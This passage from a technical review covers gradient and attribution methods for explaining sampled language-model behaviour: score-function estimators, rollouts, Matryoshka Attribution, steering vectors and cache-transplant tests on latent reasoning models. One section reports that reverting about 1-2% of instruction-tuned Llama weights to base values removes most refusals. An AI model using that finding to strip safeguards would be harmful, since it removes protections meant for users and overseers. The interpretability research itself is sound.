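The method works best when the original and flipped runs stay similar. In a program that counts successes in $n$ independent trials, a flip changes the count by one, so the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to $n$, compared with $n^3$ for the score-function estimator. A flipped token can change all the text that follows, so we shouldn't expect the same advantage in a language model. Even in the two-choice model, one run's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.223, not much below the 0.247 of the simplest score-function estimate.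 The method's standard deviation is 0.121 if we instead count flips from A to B as $x$ falls. Arya and colleagues tested the method on random walks, a version of the Game of Life and a tracking algorithm, but not on language models. In the tracking algorithm, the variance grew faster with the number of steps than for biased methods.

Another problem for attribution is that the unbiased version carries a change forward from one input, so it tests one feature at a time. Replacing the possible flips with their average makes backpropagation possible but introduces bias. The straight-through estimator is a special case of this averaging. Arya and colleagues say that developing an unbiased version that runs backward is an important open problem.

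Rollouts offer a way around this for a language model. We can use them to estimate the average outcome after each candidate token at one position, as Bigelow and colleagues did in *Forking Paths*. We then multiply each candidate's probability by its average outcome, add the products, and backpropagate from the sum while holding the outcomes fixed. In the two-choice model, the sum is P(A) × 0.900 + P(B) × 0.198, and its derivative is 0.1688. This gives the derivative along the text route through that choice for every feature at once. However, the rollouts still have to be generated, and repeating the calculation at every position would take as many as the resampling studies use.

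### Derivatives used to explain

Mohamed and colleagues list explanation and optimization as the two main uses of such derivatives. In finance, for example, analysts use them to measure how the expected value of an investment depends on its current price. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues use them to find which assumptions most affect a simulated epidemic or economy.

For language models, almost all the work on differentiating through sampling is about training. Attribution methods still tend to avoid the sampling step: Liang and colleagues hold the response fixed in DeltaTrace, and *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) discards the attributions to generated tokens and leaves them to future work. The Alignment Forum post on circuit discovery through chain of thought proposed using the score-function estimator to attribute through sampling.

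Some studies use related methods but don't attribute a model's behavior through its sampled text. *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation* (2020) uses a straight-through estimator to train one model to write text that helps another answer a question. This creates a system that produces explanations, but it doesn't trace causes in an existing one. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to search for circuits in GPT-2 small, but the choices it learns are which connections to remove, not which tokens to write. *GradAlign* (2026) uses score-function gradients to predict which practice problems will most improve a model's accuracy.

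The clearest case is Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, who trace a difference in behavior between two versions of a model to the weights that changed. They divide the weights into small groups and learn a score for each group. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose at random how many groups to keep from the first version.
2. Turn the scores into a mask with values between 0 and 1 that add up to this number. Groups with higher scores get higher values.
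3. Build a model whose weights are a mixture of the two versions, with the mask as the proportions.
4. Sample several completions of each prompt and have a judge model rate them.
5. Subtract the average rating for the prompt, divide by the spread, and use the result to weight the gradient of each completion's log-probability.
6. Backpropagate this gradient through the mask to update the scores.

Step 5 is the score-function estimator with a baseline. It estimates a gradient across the sampling step even though neither the choice of tokens nor the judge's rating is differentiable. Varying the number of groups makes the method learn a ranking that works for both small and large selections, with each smaller selection contained in the larger ones. Dividing by the spread and the length of the text changes the size of the gradient, so the scores are a ranking, not derivatives.

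The researchers applied this to refusals in two Llama models, comparing each instruction-tuned model with its base model. Restoring 1% of the larger model's weights to their base values, or 2% of the smaller model's, removed most refusals. The table shows the effects on other abilities. Expected Gradients is an attribution method that averages gradients of the same objective instead of learning scores.

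| Model | Version | School math (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 81.0% | 74.7% | 69.1% |
| | Matryoshka, 1% restored | 79.5% | 71.7% | 69.5% |
| | Expected Gradients, 1% restored | 76.5% | 47.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Original | 29.5% | 48.6% | 43.6% |
| | Matryoshka, 2% restored | 28.5% | 46.2% | 43.6% |
| | Expected Gradients, 2% restored | 10.5% | 35.1% | 32.6% |

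Both methods get past the sampling step in the same way, so the difference comes from learning the scores. The evaluation is stronger than a deletion test on a fixed response because the researchers changed the selected weights and let the model write new text. Arora and colleagues also lead a public benchmark for finding circuits, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. But the benchmark involves predicting single next tokens, so it doesn't test whether the method can handle sampled text.

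The result identifies weights that are sufficient to change the model's average behavior over many prompts. It doesn't show which sentence of a particular response led to a refusal, or how the effect divides between the text route and the cache route.

A second example is *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which studies what reinforcement learning changes in a reasoning model. The researchers froze the network, added one trainable vector to the output of each layer, and trained these vectors with score-function gradients on sampled completions. Earlier work had found that such vectors can match the performance of a fully retrained model, and they are much easier to study than billions of altered weights. Here too, the researchers used the score-function estimator for training and reached their explanation by analyzing the trained vectors.

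### Models that reason in vectors

Latent reasoning models avoid the sampling step by not writing their intermediate reasoning as tokens. In Coconut, one of the first such models, the network's final hidden state at one step becomes the input to the next. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) notes that this leaves no randomness for reinforcement learning to explore, and proposes Gumbel-softmax mixtures to restore some. The lack of a random choice helps attribution because derivatives run from the prompt through every reasoning step to the scores for the first answer token. These derivatives may still poorly predict the effects of large changes, and over many steps they can become very large or unstable.

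Some designs sample a token and also feed back a mixture. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025) shows the sampled token to the user but feeds the network an average of embeddings, with weights based on both the sampled token and the probabilities. *CoTS* combines the sampled token's embedding $E(y_t)$ with a mixture $s_t$ of likely tokens:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,E(y_t) + \alpha\, s_t$$

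Derivatives can pass through $s_t$, but $E(y_t)$ still jumps when the sampled token changes. Backpropagation through such a model would therefore give the generated step a nonzero derivative that omits part of the text route. This could be more misleading than a zero, because a reader can't tell from the value that it is incomplete.

Nobody can read fully latent reasoning or resample it sentence by sentence. *SCIT* (Suffix Cache Interchange Test) instead looks for the information inside the network by copying parts of the stored activations from one problem to another.

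In one test problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 13 balls in total. A second problem leaves her with 11 red balls instead of 5. If a transplant from the second problem carries the 11 over, the model's answer to the first should change from 13 to 11 + 8 = 19. The test counts how often the expected answer gets the highest probability among a fixed set of candidates, usually four.

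In CODI-GPT2, a small model that takes six latent steps, the values in the cache carried the result. Copying them from two of the 12 layers produced the expected answer in 88 to 91% of cases, while copying only the keys had much less effect. The information was also spread over several steps. The last cache position alone gave the expected answer 20% of the time, and the last three or more gave it at least 98% of the time. When the values in the later layers were replaced with ones from a random problem, the model kept its original answer only 21% of the time, which is about chance.

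An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave very different results. On five kinds of tasks, copying the activations from the latent steps never produced the expected answer, while copying those from the prompt did so at least 99% of the time. Copying from the prompt worked even before the first latent step. Once the latent steps had run, erasing the prompt's activations destroyed the answer, but erasing the latent steps' activations did not. The model may have finished the calculation while processing the prompt, or it may have gone back to the prompt at the end. Either way, the steps that look like reasoning didn't store the result, even though derivatives run through them without interruption.

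Even for the small model, the finding applies to only one trained copy. The researchers trained three more in a similar way, and all solved the problems with high accuracy, but copying values from the same two layers worked in only 5 to 14% of cases. Copying the whole cache still worked 87 to 91% of the time, while copying the latent steps alone worked 21 to 43% of the time and the prompt alone 14 to 43%. *SCIT* therefore doesn't assign the information to either part in these copies. The tests also need pairs of problems with exactly known answers, so they use artificial arithmetic and lookup tasks. Open-ended reasoning in vectors leaves no text to read, and there is so far no comparable way to check what the vectors contain.
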